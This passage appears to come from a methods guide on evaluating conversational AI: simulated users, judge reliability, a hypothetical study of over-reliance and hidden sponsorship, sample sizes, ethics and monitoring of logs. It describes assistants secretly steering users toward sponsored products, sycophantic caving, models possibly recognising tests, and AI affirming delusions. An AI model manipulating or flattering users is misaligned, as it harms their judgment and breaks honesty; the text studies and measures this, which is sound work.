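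Smith and colleagues distinguish persuasion, which can work through reasons that a person consciously evaluates, from manipulation, which often hides the influencer's intentions or exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses to avoid scrutiny. An evaluator can apply this distinction to a particular conversation by asking whether the reasons were true and relevant, whether the assistant described the alternatives fairly, and whether the doctor would keep her new view after learning who benefits from it and hearing the best case for the other side. She might well keep it, because a sponsor's drug is sometimes the best one, and accepting it for good reasons isn't a mistake just because the sponsor profits.

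The answers may be unclear in a single conversation, but comparing groups can help. One group would talk to an assistant with a hidden aim, and another would discuss the same topic with the same model without that aim. If the honest assistant moved people's opinions of the sponsor's drug by six points and the other moved them by ten, six points would be the effect of ordinary evidence and arguments, and the other four would be the effect of the hidden aim. The book experiments used a neutral chatbot for this comparison, but the DISARM trial had no honest AI, so its results can't be divided this way.

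Sycophancy tends to leave people more confident in the opinion they already had, so an evaluation that looks only for changes of opinion would miss most of it. To detect it, an evaluator could give doctors some cases in which the obvious first diagnosis is wrong and others in which it is right, and record how often the assistant challenges that diagnosis and how often the doctors reconsider it.

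## When simulated users can stand in for people

Measuring how often an assistant challenges a doctor's first diagnosis takes many conversations, and doctors' time is expensive. A language model playing the doctor can hold thousands of conversations overnight. *ConvApparel* (2026) gathered over 4,000 shopping conversations between people and AI to check such simulators, and it still treats live users as the gold standard. Whether a simulator is good enough depends on what the evaluator wants to measure.

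### How a simulated evaluation runs

ImpactBench, the benchmark by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, tests how models treat the people who use them. It has 809 metrics, each describing one behaviour. Of these, 460 are desirable, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, and 349 are harmful, such as excessive flattery. For each metric, the evaluation works as follows:

1. A language model writes three scenarios, each with a persona (the user's circumstances), a goal (what the user wants) and "anchors", which are things the user must do at particular turns. Each scenario has a teenage and an adult version.
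2. Claude Sonnet 5 plays the user for up to six turns. It plans each message privately and has hidden instructions to try to make the model fail.
3. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reads the finished conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred.
4. Software converts the verdict into a pass or a fail. A model passes if it showed a desirable behaviour or avoided a harmful one, and its score is the share of conversations it passed.

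Six scenarios for each of 809 metrics, run on ten models, make 48,540 conversations.

In one scenario, a learner asks the model to choose between a design course and a programming course. The simulated user presses for a direct answer and, at turn three, mentions that enrolment closes soon. The judge checks whether the model invited the learner to weigh the options herself. The anchors make conversations more comparable. With anchors, repeated runs covered different planned moves 6.1% of the time, compared with 18.9% without them.

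The models showed desirable behaviours in 68.7% of conversations and avoided harmful ones in 53.1%. They did worst on learning and skill development, where they avoided harmful behaviour 16.3% of the time. In a conversation about a job offer, GPT-5.6 Terra first helped the user compare the options, but replied "Turn down this offer" when the user became frustrated and demanded a definite answer.

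These scores describe what models do under pressure. Reviewers rated the pressure as significant or extreme in 70.9% of the conversations they sampled, so the failure rates don't estimate how often the same behaviour occurs in everyday use. The scores also don't directly measure effects on people. A model fails a metric if it writes a simulated student's whole essay, but that failure doesn't show whether a real student would have learned less. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the models may have recognised that they were being tested.

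### How far to trust the judge

Nineteen outside experts reviewed a sample of the conversations, and the judge agreed with their majority verdict in 83.3% of cases. Some of that agreement could be chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for it, much as Krippendorff's alpha did for the labels of human-like cues:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

ImpactBench's observed agreement of 0.833 and kappa of 0.667 imply that chance alone would have produced agreement in about half the cases: (0.833 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.667. The judge's agreement was about two thirds of the way from chance to perfect.

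But the experts often disagreed. On the four metrics for which several experts rated each conversation, pairs of experts gave the same verdict 44.4% to 73.3% of the time. They agreed least about whether a model had supported someone's learning step by step. The majority verdict is therefore not a firm standard, although it reduces the influence of any one expert's opinion. The experts were also unsure about some of the tests, and considered the example conversations adequate in only 20 of 33 assessments.

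The judge was fairly consistent. It assessed 240 conversations three times each and gave the same verdict every time for 82.5% of them. But a consistent verdict could still be wrong. All ten models failed every conversation that tested for harmful intrusion into people's planning, and the researchers want to check the metrics and the judge before attributing those failures to the models.

If a judge wrongly assesses one conversation in six, equally often for good and bad behaviour and for every model, the models' ranking should stay the same, but the gaps between them will shrink by a third. A true difference of 30 percentage points would look like 20. Errors that favour particular models are worse because they can change the ranking. GPT-5.6 Luna was both the judge and one of the ten models it assessed, and it ranked second on both desirable and harmful behaviours. That ranking may be accurate,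 but a second judge from another company would help rule out bias.

### More cooperative than real customers

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) compared simulated users with real people on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles airline and retail customers. 451 people and 31 simulators played the customer across the same 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, and succeeded in 77.8% of tasks with the most favourable one.

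The simulated customers made the agent's job easier. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. Simulators tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers all at once, whereas people might just ask for help with a return. People also complained when things went wrong, while simulators often politely tried another approach. A simulated doctor with these habits would mention the swollen calf in her first message, and the evaluator would never see whether the assistant could recover after settling on asthma.

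Simulators were also too positive when they rated the conversations. GPT-5.1's ratings of the agent's human-likeness were higher than people's by 55% of the scale's range, so they would be a very poor measure of anthropomorphisation. However, GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also instructed a simulator to behave more like the people in their study. Some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) makes simulated users strategically difficult without changing their goals. This may counteract their excessive cooperation, but it doesn't necessarily make them realistic.

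The human participants were paid to play customers and had no missing parcels of their own, so real customers may be even less patient.

### Errors that depend on the task and the user

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that the error introduced by simulated users varied, so evaluators can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to complete retail tasks from τ-bench with a GPT-4o agent. The 18 tasks covered six levels of difficulty, based on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer.

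The agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with US participants on tasks where it had failed all five simulated runs, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five. The simulation therefore underestimated the agent's success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on some moderate ones.

Part of this pattern may be chance. An agent that succeeds at a task one time in five has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, so some of the "impossible" tasks may just have been hard. The drop from 60% to 39.0% is harder to explain by chance, although each level contained only three tasks.

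The error also depended on how people spoke. Among US participants, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated and real success rates differed by an average of 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the difference was 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English, 15.6 in Kenya, 17.6 in Nigeria, 18.9 in India, and 18.9 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. An evaluation that used only simulated customers would have missed how much worse the agent served some people.

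The choice of simulator also changed the same agent's success rate, which rose from 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer to 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to decide who was responsible. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people, and the user alone for 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. These judgments are debatable, because an agent that fails when a customer forgets a detail could have asked for it. But a developer who saw only the simulated failures would probably work on how the agent carries out instructions and overlook how it handles confused or forgetful people.

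### Testing the simulator itself

A simulator can sound natural and still give useless feedback. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user asked two AI agents for a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered image files and the other delivered only text prompts for creating the images elsewhere, but the simulated user called both results "perfect".

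The researchers introduced ten faults into a simulator to test whether existing checks would catch such problems. For example, they made it pursue a different goal, drop the user's requirements, stop too early, approve broken work or favour one agent. Of three existing sets of checks, two caught six of the faults and one caught five. None detected the favouritism, even though it changed the agents' scores and ranks. Some combined scores were even higher for simulated users instructed to approve broken work.

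Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose checking simulators at three levels:

- **Ranking:** do simulated users put agents in the same order as real users do?
- **Population:** do simulated users, as a group, behave like real ones, for example in how they react to errors?
- **Single conversation:** does each simulated user keep the goal, requirements and manner of the particular person it represents?

The checks caught all ten faults, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the same team chose the faults. The population checks also missed the simulated users who stopped too early, because the normal simulator talked for longer than real people and cutting its conversations short made it look more realistic.

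The researchers then compared six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people had worked with AI agents on things such as apps and games. No simulator was best at all three levels. One built on Claude Sonnet 5 produced the most realistic users as a group and was nearly the best in single conversations, but an older design, SimulatorArena, was better at ranking the agents. The reported correlations imply that SimulatorArena correctly ordered about 30 of the 36 possible pairs of the nine agents, and the Sonnet simulator about 26. An evaluator choosing between assistants should therefore test a simulator's rankings directly, even if its messages are lifelike. However, the ranking test itself relied on an AI judge to label the reactions of both the real and the simulated users.

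### Which risks a simulator can reveal

Simulated users are most useful for drawing out behaviour that is visible in a transcript. The automated test of human-like cues and the benchmark with changing goals both used them this way.

| What the evaluator wants to know | What a simulated user can show | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Does the assistant invite anthropomorphisation? | Whether it claims feelings or a past during a long conversation | Whether users believe it has a mind |
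| Does it flatter? | Whether it gives way when a user insists on a wrong diagnosis | Whether flattery makes users surer of themselves |
| Does it misread instructions? | Whether it meets a hidden list of requirements | Whether real users word their requests in ways it understands |
| Do users over-rely on it? | Whether it defends its own mistakes | How often users accept those mistakes |
| Does it weaken skills or create attachment? | Whether it does the user's work or discourages goodbyes | Whether skill falls or attachment grows |
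| Does it steer choices? | Whether it favours a sponsor's product | Whether users later regret the choice |

When a simulated doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis, this shows only how the model playing her responds. The model may have more medical knowledge than the doctor it represents and catch an error she would miss, or it may agree because it tends to be polite. A simulated doctor can say she will miss the assistant, but she has no time away from it in which to do so. Testing her without the assistant can't show whether using it reduced her skill, because an ordinary conversation doesn't retrain the underlying model. She also can't come to regret following the advice, because she has no patient who could be harmed by it.

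A simulator might still predict effects that it can't undergo. Researchers could train one on records of how often real doctors accept wrong advice, then check its predictions against how new doctors respond to new assistants. If the predictions were accurate, the simulator could replace some later studies, though researchers would have to measure the effect in people first.

### Screening with simulators and checking with people

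Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. An evaluator choosing between assistants for doctors could do this in five steps:

1. Write down which decision the results will inform, and what disagreement with people would disqualify the simulator.
2. Run every assistant on every case with at least two simulators from different companies. Include some deliberately bad answers to see whether the simulated doctors object.
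3. Have experts check a sample of the judge's verdicts for each assistant and each type of behaviour.
4. Choose a sample of cases and randomly assign real doctors to the assistants. Give the doctors the same information as the simulators, but let them hold the conversations in their own way.
5. Compare the ranking of the assistants and the types of failure, both overall and for each important group of users.

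The human sample has to be large enough to show whether simulators and people favour the same assistant. The margin of error on a difference in success rates can be as large as 18 percentage points with 60 consultations per assistant, and about 10 with 200. If one assistant's success rate is five points higher with the simulators and the other's is five points higher with a small group of doctors, the evaluator has learned very little about either the assistants or the simulators.

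Similar success rates don't prove that a simulator works. Suppose an assistant fails in 40 of 200 simulated consultations and 40 of 200 real ones. In 30 of the simulated failures, it had all the facts and reasoned badly. In 28 of the real ones, the doctor left something out and the assistant never asked. The success rate is 80% in both sets, but a developer relying on the simulation would try to improve the assistant's medical knowledge when it mainly needs to ask better questions.

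An evaluator should stop using a simulator to choose between assistants if any of these things happens:

- Replacing it with another reasonable simulator changes which assistant wins.
- It approves deliberately bad answers about as often as good ones.
- Real doctors clearly do better with one assistant, and the simulator favours the other.
- A failure that is common with real doctors hardly ever appears in the simulations.
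- Its results match those of doctors on average but are badly wrong for a group that will use the product.

Real users differ from one another, so it is fair to judge a simulator against how closely one group of people matches another. Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured this by having three separate groups complete the same tasks. On their 100-point scale of similarity to real users, the groups scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0.

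A simulator that fails these checks can still help find problems. If an assistant tells a simulated doctor that it trained on a hospital ward, the transcript shows that the assistant can make such a claim, even if the simulated doctor was unrealistic. But if tests with the same simulator find no problems, the conversations may have been too easy to reveal them.

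## Designing one live study that covers all three risks

A single study can test whether over-reliance, anthropomorphisation and misalignment make one another worse, if it varies the assistant's style and its aims independently. For example, people might check a friendly assistant less carefully and so fail to notice that it is steering them towards a sponsor. Separate studies could measure each risk but could not show this effect. The study described here is hypothetical, and its figures are assumptions unless they come from a named source.

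A travel company wants to test an AI assistant that helps people plan a weekend in an unfamiliar town. Each participant has 25 minutes to complete a plan by finding ten facts, such as train times and ticket prices, and choosing one of ten hotels. One participant in 50 will win a stay at the hotel they choose, so everyone has a reason to choose carefully. The evaluator randomly assigns each person to one of four versions of the assistant.

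| | Neutral recommendations | Sponsored recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Plain style | Describes every hotel even-handedly | Promotes two hotels without saying so |
| Human-like style | Does the same, with a name, a warm tone and claims to have feelings | Promotes two hotels in the same human-like manner |

As in the book experiments, the evaluator picks the sponsored options at random for each participant, so the baseline for choosing one of the two sponsored hotels is 20%. The study has four outcomes:

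- Five of the ten facts the assistant supplies are wrong. The share of these seeded errors that remain in the finished plan measures over-reliance. The other five facts are right, so rejecting them shows under-reliance.
- Participants plan a weekend in a second town without the assistant, which tests what they can do alone.
- Questions about what the assistant wanted, and whether it cared how the weekend went, measure the attribution of intentions.
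- Participants choose a hotel, then choose again after learning which ones were sponsored. The extra switching in the sponsored versions estimates how many people the assistant led away from what they wanted.

Participants can catch every error, but only by checking a booklet of correct facts that they have open in another window. None of the errors is about a hotel, because the sales talk might otherwise change which errors people notice. If someone questions an error, every version admits the mistake and corrects it.

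When asking about intentions, the evaluator should ask about the company's aims and the assistant's own wishes separately. In the sponsored versions, somebody did set the assistant up to favour certain hotels. A participant who suspects this has understood the company's aims and may not think the software has a mind at all.

The versions should also differ only in the intended ways. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports a study with a similar design, in which 407 people discussed a fictional flood-barrier budget with an assistant that argued against the experts' recommendation. The assistant was either warm or neutral, and it either did or did not tailor its explanations to the participant's job and hobbies. Participants noticed both differences, but tailored replies were about 21 words longer, and participants rated even the neutral assistant 4.49 out of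 7 for warmth. A pilot of the travel study should check that replies are equally long across versions and that participants find the plain version plain.

### The order of the session

1. Participants give consent and write down what they want from a hotel, such as a quiet room near the station.
2. They plan the first weekend with the assistant and choose a hotel.
3. They plan the second weekend alone.
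4. They rate the assistant and answer the questions about its intentions.
5. They say what they think the study was about, and whether the assistant favoured any hotel.
6. They learn which hotels were sponsored and choose again.
7. They learn about the wrong facts, receive the correct ones and decide whether the researchers may keep their data.

Any question about favouritism would make participants wary, so it comes after both planning tasks. The delay means their impressions of the assistant may fade a little while they work alone.

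Step 6 reveals only the sponsorship, because also telling people about the wrong facts could turn them against the assistant and change their second choice for that reason instead. Smith and colleagues also split their debrief in the DISARM trial. Participants rated the AI's advice, learned its true objective, answered the same questions again and then received the full explanation. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes interviews that revealed a chatbot's strategies in stages, so that the explanation could not alter people's accounts of what they had originally believed.

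People who used a neutral version go through step 6 too, and learn which two hotels the assistant promoted to other participants.

### What to compare the assistant with

All four versions are AI assistants, so the evaluator needs at least one group without an assistant to find out whether using one makes people worse at planning alone.

| Comparison group | What participants use | What it helps to answer |
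|---|---|---|
| No AI | The booklet | Do people make these mistakes anyway, and does using the assistant affect how well they plan alone? |
| Search engine | A search page with the same wrong facts, and sponsored hotels at the top | Do people accept more from a conversation than from a page of results? |
| Human partner | A text chat with a trained person working from the same notes | Would people respond in the same way to a person? |

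If 15% of people without AI write down a particular wrong train time and 40% of people with the assistant do, the assistant has raised the rate of that error by 25 percentage points. Without the first figure, the evaluator would attribute all 40 points to the assistant.

The search page in the book experiments helped Salvi and colleagues trace the large effect to the instructions to persuade rather than the chat format.

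The comparison with a human partner is the hardest to run. At 25 minutes each, 140 conversations take about 58 hours, and the partners would have to knowingly give wrong information, which some might do unconvincingly. Researchers need this group if they want to claim that AI influences people more than other people do. The travel company can skip it because it is deciding whether to release an assistant and won't be hiring human planners instead.

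A group that works without AI must also have a fair chance to do well. If this group rushed through the booklet, the assistant would look better than it is. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, asks evaluators to state how much time human participants had and what resources they could use. For full credit, evaluators must also describe what motivated participants to do well and how much time they spent.

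### Who takes part

The participants should resemble the people who will use the product. For the travel company, that means adults who plan their own trips, including older people, people who rarely use AI and people who speak different dialects. If the company also plans to sell the assistant to travel agents, it needs a separate sample of agents, because they may spot an unlikely train time without opening the booklet.

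Finding suitable participants can take a lot of screening. Salvi and colleagues turned away 3,726 people, about 65% of those who answered their first survey, because they did not regularly read e-books. The researchers also recruited only people who had told the recruitment site they would take part in studies involving deception. These people may be more alert to tricks than ordinary customers, so the experiments may understate how easily a chatbot can steer people.

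Some online participants click through without reading. *PANEL* (2026) describes software for human evaluations that flags people who finish implausibly fast, give the same answer to every item on a scale or take part twice. Yazan and colleagues excluded 12 people who could not repeat a word the assistant had given them, and nine who finished unusually quickly or slowly. An evaluator should set such rules in advance and report how many people were excluded from each version. A chatty assistant may slow its users down, and a time limit would then exclude more of them.

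### How many people the study needs

The calculation starts with the smallest difference that would change a decision. Suppose the company would drop the human-like style if it raised the share of errors accepted from 40% to 50%. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, known as 80% power, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if the style makes no difference. The number of independent observations required in each group is:

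n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.4, p₂ is 0.5 and p is their average, 0.45. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.842 from the 80% power. The formula gives 388 people per group. Salvi and colleagues aimed for 400 per group to detect a difference of about ten points, because each participant chose only one book.

Each participant in the travel study meets five errors, so 78 people per group might seem enough. But someone who misses one error is more likely to miss the others, and five answers from one person tell us less than five answers from different people. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the correction for students taught in groups, and it works equally well for several answers from one person:

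design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

Here m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With five errors and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, and the rest is simple:

388 × 1.8 / 5 ≈ 140 people per group

140 / 0.85 ≈ 165 people per group, allowing for 15% dropout

Analysing the 700 answers in each group as if they were independent would make the margins of error about a quarter too narrow. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the same problem in surveys of patients who share a medical practice.

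The correlation is a guess, and a small pilot would be too noisy to improve it much. If it is 0.4, the study would need 202 people per group. Adding more errors helps less than one might expect. With ten errors and a correlation of 0.2, the study would still need 109 people per group. The assistant would also be wrong about every fact in the plan, and even the most trusting users might notice that.

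A "group" here means everyone with the same style, so the study needs 280 people, 70 for each of the four versions. It can also measure the effect of sponsorship with the same 280 people, since half of them have a sponsored version. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that used the same design to test aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug in 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks. Some received both drugs, some received one and some received neither.

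The first hotel choice gives only one observation per participant. With 140 people per group, the study could reliably detect a rise from 20% to 35% in the share choosing a sponsored hotel. That is enough if the effect is roughly as large as it was for books.

The unaided test is the weakest part of the study because it could reliably detect a difference between the two styles only if it were at least about 0.34 standard deviations. Adding 140 people without AI and comparing them with all 280 users would lower the smallest detectable difference to about 0.29. In the earlier experiments with fractions and reading questions, the effects of AI use on problems solved alone ranged from 0.20 to 0.45, so the travel study could miss the smaller ones.

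A human-partner group would need more conversations, because people who talk to the same partner tend to have similar results. Suppose seven partners talk to 20 participants each, with a correlation of 0.05 between participants who share a partner. The design effect is 1.95, so for an outcome like the hotel choice, 140 conversations provide only about as much information as 72 independent ones.

### Whether style matters more when there is something to sell

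The company may also want to know whether the human-like style does more harm when the assistant has a sponsor. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that one feature changes the effect of the other. Suppose these are the true rates at which people accept errors:

| | Plain | Human-like | Effect of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 40% | 45% | 5 points |
| Sponsored | 40% | 55% | 15 points |
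| Average | 40% | 50% | 10 points |

The average effect of style is ten points, and its two separate effects also differ by ten points. The evaluator can estimate the average by comparing one half of the participants with the other, but estimating the difference means comparing four quarters, which doubles the margin of error. Bringing the margin back down takes four times as many people, so the study would need about 1,120 people before dropout instead of 280.

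Many interactions are smaller than this. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) gives half the size of the average effect as a reasonable assumption. Here, an interaction of that size would require 4,480 people. A study with 80% power to detect the average effect has only 10% power to detect an interaction that small. If the interaction is statistically significant in such a study, the estimate will on average be more than three times too large.

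These multiples depend on how one defines an interaction. Walwyn and colleagues explain that the statistician Frank Yates defined it as half the difference between the two effects, which gives it the same margin of error as the average effect. By that definition, the interaction in the table is five points, but detecting it still takes 1,120 people. An evaluator can avoid confusion by writing down the expected percentage for each version, as in the table.

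*Personalized to Persuade* shows why it is tempting to test how an assistant's features interact. A warm tone made the untailored assistant about seven points less persuasive, measured by how far people's confidence in the experts fell on a 100-point scale. With tailored explanations, the estimates imply that warmth made it about four points more persuasive. Averaged across the tailored and untailored versions, warmth reduced persuasion by only 1.5 points, so the average alone would have suggested that warmth hardly matters. But the estimated effects of warmth, of tailoring and of the two combined were all smaller than the study could reliably detect, so they may be exaggerated.

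With 280 people, the travel company should treat the average effect of style as its main question and report the interaction as a rough estimate. If the human-like style has a significant effect in the sponsored versions but not in the neutral ones, the company should not conclude that the two effects differ, because one may have fallen just inside the threshold for significance and the other just outside it. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, describes this mistake as very common.

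### How the study can fail

| What goes wrong | How it shows | How to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions reveal the purpose | Many people correctly guess what the study is about | Ask about the assistant only after people finish planning |
| Errors are too obvious | Nearly everyone catches them, whichever version they use | Test the errors in a pilot and replace the easy ones |
| The versions differ in more than style | One gives longer or more agreeable replies | Compare transcripts before the study starts |
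| The developer updates the model midway | Answers to a fixed set of daily test questions change | Use a fixed model version, and assign people to every version each day |
| More people leave one version than another | Completion rates differ between groups | Record when and why people leave |
| Researchers measure many outcomes and report one | The main outcome in the report isn't the one in the original plan | Publish the plan before collecting data |

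Piloting can help evaluators fix a measure that would otherwise be uninformative. When Salvi and colleagues first offered people $2 in place of their book, almost everyone took the money. After they reduced the offer to $1, about 35% kept the book, which left room for the chatbot to affect people's choices.

Model updates are a greater danger in long studies. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), 47 people each rated 620 answers from ten models, which took around 60 hours per person. This part of the study ran between December 2025 and February 2026, when all ten models were available. The travel study takes an hour per person, and the company could finish it in a week or two.

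Uneven dropout can create a false effect or exaggerate a real one. Suppose 165 people start with each style, and 16 leave the plain assistant while 33 leave the human-like one. Among those who finish, people accept 40% of the assistant's errors with the plain style and 50% with the human-like style. If the 33 left because they found the assistant's manner irritating, they may also have been harder to fool. Had they stayed and accepted only 20% of errors, the rate for the human-like style would have been 44%, and the difference would have shrunk from ten points to four (assuming that those who left the plain assistant were typical). Evaluators should publish this kind of calculation whenever dropout is uneven.

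Testing many outcomes raises the chance of a false positive. The travel study has four outcomes, and the evaluator can test each for effects of style, sponsorship and their interaction. If nothing had any effect and these 12 tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 46%. The evaluator should therefore name one main outcome in advance, in this case the share of errors accepted.

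A published plan is also useful when predictions fail. Salvi and colleagues had predicted that "Sponsored" labels would reduce persuasion, that more people would keep their book after using a chatbot, and that the debrief would not change people's choices. They reported that the results supported none of these predictions. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) covers four experiments, one of which had no registered plan of its own. The paper labels all analyses of that experiment exploratory and lists every departure from the plans for the other three.

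### Consent, deception and debriefing

People can't consent to every detail of this study in advance, because anyone who knew about the five errors would look for them. The researchers can still be honest in the consent form by explaining that participants will plan a trip with an AI, that some of its information may be wrong and that they will learn the rest at the end. The form for *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) included the words "we will not describe all study details up front". Participants in the conspiracy experiments received a warning that the information they saw might not be accurate.

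Such a warning probably makes people check more than they normally would. The comparison between versions is still fair, since everyone reads the same form, but the study would then underestimate the share of errors that ordinary customers accept.

Some studies go further and give a false purpose. Participants in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) thought they were judging how useful a cybersecurity chatbot was, but the researchers were studying whether participants trusted it. The chatbot gave wrong advice in the last two of five tasks. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the deception, taught everyone the correct advice and asked them to sign the real consent form. Anyone who refused would have their data deleted and still receive full pay. The travel company doesn't need a false purpose, because it can truthfully say that it is studying how people plan trips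 with AI. An independent ethics committee should still review the design, since the study withholds information and supplies false facts.

The debrief should tell each participant what happened to them in the study. *Tailored to you* (2026) used a different message for each version of its chatbot, telling participants what the chatbot had remembered about them and how to have their data removed. In the travel study, the message would list the five wrong facts beside the correct ones, name the sponsored hotels and explain that the assistant's claims to have feelings were scripted. It should add that the researchers made the errors easy to miss, so that participants don't feel stupid for missing them. The researchers could then ask a few questions about the facts to check whether the correction had worked. Winners should receive the hotel they choose after learning about the sponsorship, so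 that they aren't held to an earlier choice they regret.

Some people could be hurt despite a good debrief. A machine that claims to care might upset someone who is grieving or very lonely, and sponsored recommendations could harm someone in debt. The evaluator can use a few screening questions to begin with adults who are not in obvious difficulty, but the results then won't apply to the people most at risk. A later study could include them with a milder human-like version, no hidden sponsor and a clinician on call. If the company recruits travel agents through their employers, their managers should not learn who took part or how well they did.

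### When to stop early

Before the study begins, the evaluator should decide what would halt it. One report of serious distress should pause the study until someone outside the research team has reviewed the case. So should any dangerous advice that the researchers did not script, such as a wrong answer about a food allergy. Another good reason to pause is an unusual number of people asking to withdraw their data after the debrief, which suggests that many participants would not have agreed to take part if they had known what the study involved. Participants must be able to leave at any point without losing their pay, even though this may raise the dropout rate.

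Stopping a study because the results look good is a statistical mistake. If researchers test for a significant difference five times as the data come in, and stop as soon as they find one, the risk of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. The evaluator should either wait until everyone has finished or use a stricter threshold for each early test.

### What to record and report

A final score can't show how a participant came to accept an error. In *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, Xuan, Song and colleagues (May 2026) argue that evaluators should treat the whole interaction as evidence and state exactly how they turn it into a judgment. They count an evaluation as interactive only if the system's actions affect what happens next and that effect matters to the judgment. A fixed series of prompts therefore doesn't qualify, however long it is. The travel study can apply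 their recommendations as follows.

| What to report | In the travel study |
|---|---|
| System | The model version, its instructions, its memory and any search tools |
| Protocol | The opening screen, the 25-minute limit, how the assistant responds when someone questions an error, and how the researchers clear its memory between participants |
| Record of the interaction | Every message, every booklet page opened and every change to the plan, with times |
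| Outcome | How good the finished plan is, and how well people plan alone |
| Process | How often people check a fact, and whether the assistant corrects an error when they question it |
| Risk | Errors accepted, sponsored hotels chosen and choices changed after the debrief |
| Variation | How much results differ between participants, between errors and between groups of users |

Xuan and colleagues recommend reporting outcome, process and risk separately, because a single score can hide an increase in risk that outweighs a gain in outcome. Suppose people using one version of an assistant produce nearly perfect plans, but 60% of them choose a sponsored hotel. People using another version produce slightly worse plans, and 20% choose one. The two versions might get the same overall score, though a customer would have good reason to prefer the second.

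The results also apply only to the complete system the company tests, such as its assistant with a particular set of instructions and a hotel database. Another company using the same model could get different results. Xuan and colleagues therefore want reports to make clear whether they compare models or finished products.

Recording this much reduces users' privacy. Oktar and colleagues point out that good evaluation may require more data on professionals, which would reduce their privacy and perhaps that of their employers and clients. Even a travel plan can reveal an illness or an affair. The company could publish the assistant's instructions, the planted errors and anonymised scores, and let outside researchers read the conversations on a secure computer without taking copies away.

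## Monitoring conversations after release

The travel company's study could easily miss a rare harm. If one conversation in 1,000 goes badly wrong, there is a 76% chance that this happens to none of the study's 280 participants. After release, customers might have a million conversations in a week, and about 1,000 of them would go badly wrong. The company's conversation logs would contain those cases, but finding them by hand would mean reading everybody's private conversations.

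### How a company searches its logs

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched for conversations in which Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, might be undermining its users' judgment. (Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic.) They used Clio, a tool that lets researchers see patterns in conversations without reading them. The analysis had five steps:

1. The researchers drew 1,499,397 conversations at random from one week in December 2025.
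2. A small, cheap model discarded those with little relevance, such as purely technical requests, and left 110,233.
3. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for several kinds of problem.
4. The same model wrote a short description of what the user and the AI had done.
5. Software converted each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions had similar numbers, and grouped the ones that were close together. A model then summarised each group, with illustrative phrases instead of exact quotations.

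For the human check, only one person rated 50 of the conversations that users had given a thumbs up or down, using all seven of the study's scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". In a separate test, the screening model wrongly discarded 12% of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe for at least one problem.

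### Conversations that could undermine judgment

Sharma and colleagues call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript seldom shows what someone values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

| Potential for | What the classifier looked for | Severe example |
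|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI supports false or doubtful beliefs | It confirms a user's delusion |
| Value judgment distortion | The user leaves moral judgments to the AI | The user trusts only the AI's view of right and wrong |
| Action distortion | The user leaves value-laden decisions to the AI | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life |

Severe potential was most common for reality distortion, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each still appeared at the severe level in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

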